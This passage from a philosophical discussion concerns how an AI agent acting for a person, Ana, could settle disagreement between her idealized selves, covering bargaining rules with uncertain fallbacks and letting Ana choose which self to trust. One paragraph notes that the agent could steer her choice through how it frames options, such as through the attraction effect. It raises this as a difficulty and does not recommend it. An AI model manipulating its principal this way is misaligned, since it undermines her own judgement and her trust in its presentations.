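Bossert and Peters also consider parties who are too cautious to average their gains across fallbacks. Each party judges a rule by the smaller of the two gains it would receive under two possible fallbacks. A rule fails if some other pair of outcomes, one for each fallback, would make that smaller gain larger for everyone. With the joint project, Nash's solution gives Ana's selves gains of (20, 50) from the status quo and (40, 20) from inaction, so the smaller gain is 20 for each. It fails because a rule that equalizes their gains would give each self at least 26.7 under either fallback.

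Bossert and Peters prove that a rule passes their test only if one of the two fallbacks gives every party at least as large a gain as the other does. The parties' gains must rise and fall together along a fixed path. Equal gains follow one such path, but in general we have to specify how large a gain for self A goes with a given gain for self B, which again depends on the units.

Averaging the fallbacks and then applying Nash's solution needs no common scale, and the exact probabilities matter less when there is a good compromise. The joint project remains the bargain as long as the status quo has a probability of at least a third. But an extreme fallback can dominate the average. Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to the worst case of (−1,000, −10,000) and divides the rest equally between the status quo and inaction. Without the joint project, Ana would then spend the year on research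 with a probability of 99.95%. With the joint project available, the bargain would still be c.

These probabilities make sense when there is a fact to discover, such as whether the laboratory renews contracts automatically. Random dictatorship and the status quo are different ways of deciding what counts as a gain, and no evidence would show that one of them is the true fallback. An agent could still weight them by how strong it thinks the arguments for each are, but it would then have to defend those weights, which is the kind of defence it hoped to avoid by averaging.

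### Letting Ana decide

Ana herself could choose between her idealized selves' recommendations. In one version, modelled on trusteeship, she chooses which idealized self to entrust with her life. No self has authority over her until she gives it, but the one she chooses then decides what is best for her, without having to follow her present wishes.

Giving Ana the final decision may seem odd when she was idealized because she is badly informed, but a defender can reply that idealization was meant to remove mistakes, and self A and self B have already had theirs removed. Ana can't choose a self that mistakenly wants her to drink poison. If the two selves are equally well informed, her preference for one of them is a less arbitrary way to choose than a coin toss. It also makes the result easier for her to accept than the output of a complicated calculation might be.

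She could still change her mind, but not as though she had never chosen. If she entrusts her life to self A and regrets it a year later, her idealized selves will then be versions of a woman who has made promises at the laboratory and given up other plans. A self that recommends a year at home has to take those promises and abandoned plans into account.

This reply removes ignorance from the recommendations, but Ana could still choose between them in ignorance. She may not know what a year of uninterrupted research would be like, or how she would come to feel about having missed a year with her children. If she chooses from short descriptions, she will rely on the same guesses that made idealization seem necessary. If the agent first makes her vividly aware of both lives, it has to decide how to do so, and her answer could depend on which life it presents first, just as the surgeon's could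 depend on whether he reads or lives with the religious order first. The agent would then have idealized her again, in one of several defensible ways.

Ana's agent could also influence her choice, without telling her anything false, through which recommendations it shows her and what it shows beside them. De Clippel and Eliaz describe an attraction effect that appears when people have to weigh conflicting criteria, as Ana does. In the typical experiment, people split about evenly between two options until the experimenter adds a third that only one of them beats, and then the vast majority choose that one.

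Choosing a self also rules out the joint project, because self A would recommend a and self B would recommend b. Ana would do better to choose among the options after seeing how each self views them. She could also choose among the bargains that different fallbacks produce. When the joint project is available, the bargains from the status quo, random dictatorship and inaction range from (80, 60) to (60, 70). If she picks the wrong one out of ignorance, neither self loses more than 20 units, compared with the difference of 100 between a and b.

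That seems a reasonable role for her judgement, if she is willing to use it. If she puts off the decision, her agent will have to either renew her commitments while she thinks or let them lapse.
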